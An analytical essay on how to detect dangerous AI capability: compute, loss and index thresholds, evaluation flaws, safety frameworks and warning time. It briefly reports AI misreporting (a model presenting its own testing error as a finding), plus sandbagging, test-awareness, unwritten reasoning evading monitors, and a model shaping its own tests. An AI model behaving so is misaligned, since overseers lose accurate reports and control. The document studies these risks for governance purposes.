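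**Staff surveys** are easy to run, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and her estimate depends heavily on its assumptions.

Anthropic's February risk report cited an earlier survey by the company to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed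 up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic now expects this to happen.

**Controlled trials** don't rely on people's impressions. Researchers randomly decide which tasks a developer may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has found that newer models speed developers up, but it now considers its trials unreliable. People who depend on AI may not want to join any such trial because they might have to work without it, so those who take part are likely to be the ones it helps least. A trial of individual tasks would also miss the time that researchers spend waiting for computers.

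**Spending and computing power** are harder to misjudge because companies already keep accounts. If AI takes over research, a company is likely to spend a growing share of its research budget on chips and a shrinking share on salaries. The share spent on chips could also rise because chips became more expensive, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading it alongside other measures.

The split of a company's computing power between making models more capable and making them safer would show whether safety research was keeping up. METR had planned to check this split at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report such figures to governments in confidence, and that governments could publish industry-wide totals. This would protect most trade secrets while letting outsiders see whether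 the balance was changing.

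## Can one general measure of capability serve as the marker?

Tests for particular abilities can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. A measure of general capability might catch it, because a model that improves at nearly everything probably also improves at things nobody has tested. Governments and companies have three candidates for such a measure: the amount of computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, and a combined score on many tests.

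### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

operations ≈ 6 × adjustable values in the model × tokens of training text

For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

As a legal threshold, this number has obvious attractions. A developer knows it before training starts, and anyone with access to the company's records can check it. Lawmakers have used two values:

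| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; applied since August 2025 |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | 10²⁶ | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

These rules use the number mainly to decide which companies have to assess their models and report on them, not as proof that a model is dangerous. Under the EU's law, for example, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it doesn't.

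Training computation becomes a less reliable marker of capability every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year (an invented rate). A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. It would then be well below California's threshold but just as capable.

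This has already happened to some of the best models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had guessed much higher numbers. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Computation would still matter a great deal to such a developer, which would use much of it for experiments and for generating training data.

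Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. At the invented rate above, the same problem would return after about two years.

Training compute also misses the gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that the laws largely assume bigger pretraining runs make models more capable. Training compute is a bad way to decide which models are dangerous, though it is still reasonable to use it to decide whom to ask for test results.

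### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining instead of the effort that went into it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure its loss, researchers take text the model hasn't seen and check how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

cross-entropy loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(loss)

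Suppose the text continues with "gray squirrel", and the model gave "gray" a probability of 1/8 and then "squirrel" a probability of 1/2. The loss is (2.08 + 0.69)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity.

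In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that this number tracks something fundamental. He thinks most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a system to predict or compress an enormous amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor needs to store only the data it fails to predict.

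机器之心 also lists his practical reasons. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary tests. It could also give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

### The 2026 drop in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures in November 2026, although they showed competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

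If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as in the formula above, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, while GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 means that it typically gave it about 47%.

One reason not to read the steep line as a lasting new pace is that the measurement may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the text sample was small, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, and the token change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

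The other explanation is that OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss would fall quickly for a while and then slow down. gw treats this as the leading explanation, not a proven one, and nine months of data can't rule it out.

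### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". None of them would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes down and looks for signs of misbehavior. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse as models improve. Once developers met the milestone, they would set the next limit.

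He also names a range. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732, according to 机器之心, so the time left depends on which trend continues:

time left = (0.732 − level) / yearly fall in loss

At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.7 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68. If gw is right, the actual times are probably somewhere in between.

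A single limit for all the companies would need a shared measurement, which they don't have. Faisal explains that each company reports loss using its own data and units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's published losses, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, are far below OpenAI's, but Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic also splits words into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token.

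For example, suppose one model treats "squirrel" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so it also gives the whole word 1/4. The models predicted the word equally well, but the first has a loss per token of 1.39 and the second has 0.69.

Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this difference. Both models need 2 bits to encode the eight letters of "squirrel", or 0.25 bits per byte. The AI company Magic uses this measure in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* to compare its models with other developers'. The comparison would still need a shared set of test documents, because a model trained mostly on code will look better on code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland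 and Westover (2026) think an outside organization could put one together fairly easily.

### Capability indexes

A capability index measures the finished model, after reinforcement learning. The simplest index would average test scores, but developers rarely run all their models on the same tests. A test that suits one generation of models is too easy for later generations and too hard for earlier ones.

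The research group Epoch AI gets around this with a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each test together. In outline:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. On an invented test with a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 150 about 88%, and one at 170 more than 99%. The test distinguishes well between models from 130 to 150, but it can barely distinguish a model at 170 from one at 180. Harder tests cover that higher range, and models that took both kinds of test make it possible to put them on the same scale. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

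The formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Stretching the whole scale would also change nothing, as long as s shrank to match. Someone therefore has to fix two points, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, those points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Had Epoch AI chosen 0 and 100 instead, the same model, OpenAI's o3, would have scored 84 rather than 147.

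A ten-point gain therefore means a fixed improvement in the odds of success on a given test, but it has no fixed meaning outside the tests. It could turn a useless assistant into a useful one for a weapon-maker, or it could make no difference. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93, with a plausible range from 146.57 to 152.57, so it couldn't tell whether that model was better or worse than GPT-5.

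An index shows the pace of progress better than its causes. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that OpenAI's pace about doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

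### When loss and capability come apart

In his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal and 机器之心 both report the figures he uses, which set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's public scores show the same pattern:

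| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

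Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit. This makes it a seriously flawed warning sign. Anyone watching only OpenAI's loss would have seen little change in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because, as Mowshowitz observes, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

In 2026 the two measures diverged in the other direction, as OpenAI's loss fell much faster without a matching acceleration in the index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis for this gap on December 5, which is that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a hard task may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a model could improve at single predictions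 without improving as much at long reasoning.

### Getting around a limit

Companies usually want good scores, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to make their loss look worse, and Kaplan thinks they could do so with almost no downside. A developer could change how training winds down, or train the model partly on a different objective, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Lowering a score on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

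Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, and Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice most blatant cheating. They worry more about honest ambiguity, such as when a company has a good technical reason for switching to predicting several tokens at a time.

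Kaplan also fears that if a cap kept companies from improving pretraining, they would take smaller pretrained models and apply far more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that better pretraining helps, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through a similar later stage of training. Their scores for misaligned behavior (lower is better) fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

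That evidence is thin, since it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it was being audited. He acknowledges the opposite risk too, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. He expects monitoring models to improve at the same time, but nobody has shown that they will keep up.

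A limit on loss would also leave companies free to discover better methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. Suppose loss would have fallen by 0.156 over a year, but a limit kept it constant while research continued. When the limit ended, the next model could achieve most of that reduction at once. Someone who stole the methods, or a company that broke the agreement, could do so before the limit ended. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or make them wait before using a new model.

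### A limit without a danger point

Pachocki had anticipated some of this. Larsen and colleagues list the four difficulties he named himself:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any test result that people could act on.
- Loss misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable.

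Larsen and colleagues take the third seriously, because further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They are much less worried about the second and fourth, because they think companies should slow down now, and any reasonable number will do for that purpose. Those two would matter if the aim were to find the moment when AI becomes dangerous. They judge Pachocki's proposal "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

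This seems right. People often use the same number to mark where danger begins and to set a shared limit, but these are separate uses. A speed limit is useful even though crashes don't begin at any particular speed, as long as drivers agree on the limit and the police can measure speed. Loss or an index could serve in the same way if companies agreed on how to measure it and let outsiders check the results.

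Neither is enough to determine when to start worrying. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7 comes closest, but it is an extrapolation from recent progress, and he says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear in that range. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. That is a large step for the index, but Anthropic would have to test the new model specifically to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon or could evade its monitors.

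Kaplan accepts this in his alternative. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. He doesn't say what result on any of these measures should make a company stop.

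## Can tests be trusted to give warning in time?

A company that has decided which test result should make it stop still has to get that result in time. In February 2026, Anthropic had a written threshold for automated research and tests for it, but its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did too well for the tests to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees instead.

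### Tests that make a model look too weak

A test can miss much of what a model can do if it elicits the model's abilities poorly. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much faster a model can make a piece of chip software run, and the company considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This was more than twice its result with the standard scaffold, which must therefore have been below 214-fold, short of the 300-fold mark.

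Anthropic tries to limit this error by testing versions of a model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counting the best score any of them gets. This helps with refusals and with versions that happen to be weak in one area. It doesn't help if someone builds a better scaffold after release, so companies also need to retest old models. Microsoft promises in its safety framework to do this at least every six months. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that seven of 12 companies said little or nothing about how later improvements could make a model more capable.

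Models can also sometimes recognize a test, and may behave better during it than in ordinary use. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence, but an alarming one is still cause for concern. Testers can make tests more like real work and compare the results with the model's behavior in actual use. Anthropic did some of this for Opus 4.6 by observing trial use inside the company.

Mowshowitz suggests comparing a model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless ones that need similar skills. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on general biology tests but was slightly less helpful to experts in a weapons-related trial, which he finds suspicious. Chance could explain such a small difference. Anthropic checked a sample of 1,000 test records for deliberate underperformance and found no explicit case, but admitted that it could easily have missed a subtle one.

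### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Its automated tests used much shorter tasks, so they could show that a model was unable to do the job but not that it was able to. Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of them, the tests were saturated and could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

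Anthropic's hacking tests had the same problem. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in one set when given 30 tries at each, and the company said it could no longer use its existing tests to track progress.

Anthropic was left with the staff survey, which asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely even with three months of work on better tools, three thought it likely with such work, and two thought it was already possible. Some of those last five had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, so the final count was zero out of 16.

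Anthropic had a reason to follow up, but its account mentions no check on the 11 who had given the reassuring answer. Questioning only the people who said yes could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. The employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that people using the same tool can judge it very differently.

Mowshowitz also objects that the survey asked what was more likely than not. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 10% chance that the model could do the job, all would have answered no, yet a 10% chance is far too high to rule that out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's judgment of the risk also rested primarily on this survey, which METR considered little evidence either way.

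Anthropic handled the problem better by preparing as though the model might have crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required strong security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. When it released the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write a report meeting that standard for every more capable model. It did so for Opus 4.6, so the outcome of the survey mattered less. This approach is harder to follow when the next level requires a company to stop training, because the company would then have to stop, at great expense, even if it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

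Harder tests help too, but they may not stay hard for long. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### Tests that make a model look too strong

High scores can also exaggerate what a model can do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the capability index. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

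An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks make models look more capable than they are. Test designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare them with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

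The top models in that round also met only 65% of the requirements on the graders' lists, on average. Hong and colleagues call this a failed task, since a manager would reject or revise the same work from an employee. The requirements the models missed may also be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

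The trial is good evidence that index scores hide large differences in practical ability, but "no task" is less sweeping than it sounds. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If the group removes each task that a model masters, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

A model can also be dangerous without meeting an employee's standard. An employer needs reliable work, but a hacker may need only one success in 100 attempts. For threats like that, testers should estimate how many attempts an attacker could make. Epoch AI's method suits questions about automating research much better, because bad judgment in research can waste weeks of computing time. The method costs more than an automatic test because people who know the work have to read every answer.

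### Thresholds without numbers

Even an accurate test is of little use if nobody can say which result should trigger concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' written policies on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new research. The scores don't cover the new policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

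The policies were weak on several things that a warning system needs:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and none scored above 10%.
- All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check.
- The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

These grades assess companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company could score well while breaking detailed promises, and careful staff would not save a company with a vague policy from a bad score. Vagueness is still a real fault in a threshold, because people outside the company can't tell when it should act. The graders, from SaferAI, had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

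Jackson and colleagues criticize the phrase "meaningful uplift" for lacking a number. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes ways to supply that number. One method is to estimate how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a success would do, first without AI and then with it.

Suppose 50 groups a year attempt some attack and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That is 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. If a model raises the success rate to three in 1,000, the figure becomes 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. A company could then define meaningful uplift as anything that adds more than, say, 0.02 successful attacks a year. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Jackson and colleagues warn that test scores are better evidence of whether an ability exists than of how likely anyone is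 to use it. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will also get harder to know how people would have done without it. Even so, a rough number would be better than a word like "meaningful", because critics could say which input they think is wrong.

### How Google DeepMind changed its thresholds

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its safety framework with version 3.0 during the SaferAI study, which compares the two texts:

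| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| The written argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" through further testing and analysis of threats | "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
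| Comparison with competitors | No provision | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |

The first change removes both the number and the fixed baseline. Suppose AI progress ran at a pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.8 in 2025 (invented figures). A pace of 2 in 2026 would be double the old baseline, so it would match the example in version 2.0. But it would be only 11% faster than in 2025, which by then is also part of the historical record. Under the new wording, the company could reasonably say either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

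Anthropic's precise wording made a difference. Its threshold specified a doubling, so METR could argue about whether a speed-up of 1.97 times was close enough.

The last change lets one careless release make the next one look safer if each company judges its model against what competitors have already released.

Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for these changes, and version 3.0 covers more kinds of risk than most companies' policies do. But the study found no clear justification for the weaker wording, so outsiders can't tell whether the company changed it because of something it learned or because it wanted more freedom.

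xAI's timing looks worse. Its draft framework from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, and the final version in August removed them. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A draft isn't a promise, but people who had read it might reasonably have expected a response.

By contrast, Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so critics could at least answer its reasons. Companies should explain every change this way. They could also report the next model's results under both the old and the new wording, which would show whether the change had affected a decision.

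### Who decides what a result means

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, made the final decision about Opus 4.6 after another team inside the company had reviewed and criticized the evidence. That is more structure than most companies describe. In the SaferAI study, Anthropic was the only company with a clearly described executive in charge of AI risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. OpenAI's policy has a different strength in that its board can reverse management's decisions.

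But company staff have a lot to lose from a delay, and they work under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for the model's own tests and to analyze the results. It didn't think this had distorted anything, but it warned that a model with bad aims could influence the tests this way, and that hurried staff might accept code they didn't fully understand.

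Outsiders can correct for some of this if they get enough time and access. AISI had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, another testing group, didn't have enough time to reach a formal assessment. Three days is enough to run existing automated tests, but not to build a new one when the model does something unexpected.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

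Companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone build a weapon. Readers who can't see the evidence can still learn something from an evaluator who has seen it. Anthropic let METR read the full report on Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version. A good agreement would list the permitted reasons for redaction in advance and let the evaluator say publicly whether the redacted parts change the conclusion.

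### How twelve months of warning can shrink

If an ability grows at a steady rate, the warning time depends on how far below the dangerous level the marker is:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / marker level) − delays

METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, a marker set at a tenth of the dangerous level gives about 12 months of warning (3.6 × log₂ 10) if someone notices immediately when it is reached.

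Usually nobody will. The delays in this example are invented:

| What goes wrong | Months of warning left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Weak elicitation shows only half of the model's ability | 8.4 |
| The company also waits two months before testing the model | 6.4 |
| It then uses the model internally for three months before telling anyone outside | 3.4 |

The company in this example has 6.4 months to respond, but a government has only 3.4. The internal lead is a realistic concern, since Anthropic's strongest model in November was well ahead of the best one it had released. If the danger comes from the company's internal use of the model, such as automating AI research, it could arrive before the public has heard of the model.

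Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law. With no other delays, the marker would have to be at about a hundredth of the dangerous level, and with the 8.6 months of delays in the table, at about a five-hundredth. A model at that level won't look frightening, so people would have to agree to act on a result that seems harmless.

The measurements may be too rough to give warning in time. METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November rate, a horizon takes about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top, which is longer than the entire warning period. The dangerous level is even less certain, because nobody has measured it for any of these markers. If it were a quarter of what people assumed, they would lose two doublings, or 7.2 months, of warning.

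Some delays help defenders. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models anyone can download are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That lag offers no protection from the closed models themselves, but a company that finds a dangerous hacking ability in one could use the time to help others fix their software, provided that it keeps the model secure and tells them promptly.

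Testing during training and reporting results on unreleased models would recover much of the lost time. Companies should also set markers low enough to allow for the remaining delays.

### The same faults in animal-comparison tests

Animal-comparison tests share most of these problems. In the Animal-AI tests, language models had to use an awkward interface that may have hidden some of their ability, which is a failure of elicitation. The simple program that added up colors showed that the tests can also make an agent look more capable than it is. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated eight weeks after the first modest success.

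Tests of animal-level learning have an advantage over Anthropic's staff survey because a computer can check whether an agent found the food. Companies also have little reason to cheat on them at present. That would change if a law restricted any model that reached the level of a cat, since a developer could then benefit from a low score.

The weakest part of these tests is their threshold. "Cat level" is even vaguer than "meaningful uplift", because people haven't agreed on the tasks, the passing score or who would decide. Someone who disliked a result could ask for a different task or a different animal, and there would be no written definition to check that demand against.

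It is also impossible to calculate how much warning such a marker would give, because nobody has measured how fast AI's ability to learn like a cat is growing or how far the marker is from the dangerous level.

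## Should anyone wait for a marker before taking the risk seriously?

If nobody can calculate how much warning a marker would give, it may be a mistake to wait for one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now works on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case against waiting in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

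### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so they all tried to look calm while they checked the others' reactions, and everyone saw calm faces.

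Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to react. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He argues that no AI milestone short of AGI itself will have this effect, for several reasons:

1. Even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge when it will come. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.
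2. AI researchers judge how far away AGI is partly by how hard their own work feels. It will always feel hard, because companies pay them to do things that aren't easy yet.
3. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones that turned out to be easier than people thought, so someone can always argue that the latest milestone means little.

Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than experts expected, and he could easily have listed others that arrived later. His examples show that "not for decades" is an unreliable forecast, but they don't show that AGI is near, and he doesn't claim that they do. The third reason has held up well. In 2017, he imagined future skeptics saying that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do that, and people still disagree about whether it is a sign of danger.

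He also borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in 30 years, people would start preparing today. LeCun would presumably answer that nobody has seen a spaceship. The analogy works only for people who already accept that dangerous AI is coming but are putting off preparing because it seems far away.

### How concern usually builds

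In *Beyond fire alarms*, the researcher Katja Grace (2021) replies that real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky says. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then readily followed someone in a vest who told them to go. Grace thinks alarms help partly by waking people up, partly by giving them a reason they can cite for leaving besides their own fear, and partly because an authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

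Grace doubts that society needs a single moment when everyone agrees. Concern about the ozone layer began with small groups of scientists. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences then found strong support for their hypothesis, and national bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Concern about early genetic engineering also grew from a few worried people, and other scientists opposed them until the end. She thinks people should correct for the pressure to look relaxed and keep weighing the evidence, but shouldn't jump into action just because no alarm will ever come.

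The record since 2017 supports parts of both arguments. As Yudkowsky predicted, no milestone has produced general agreement. But concern has grown, as Grace would expect, and AI companies now have written safety policies, which hardly existed in 2017.

Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Someone writes the evacuation rule long before there is any smoke, when being cautious doesn't make anyone look frightened. If-then commitments work the same way, because a company that has already promised to act on a test result doesn't have to decide when the result arrives whether it is overreacting. A government could also set up an alarm for animal-level learning, but only if it took the risk seriously enough to write the rule first.

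### The case for precaution, and what precaution costs

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, argues for acting despite uncertainty. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue for developing safer alternatives to AI agents. The principle holds that uncertainty isn't a good reason to delay protection against severe or irreversible harm. People usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

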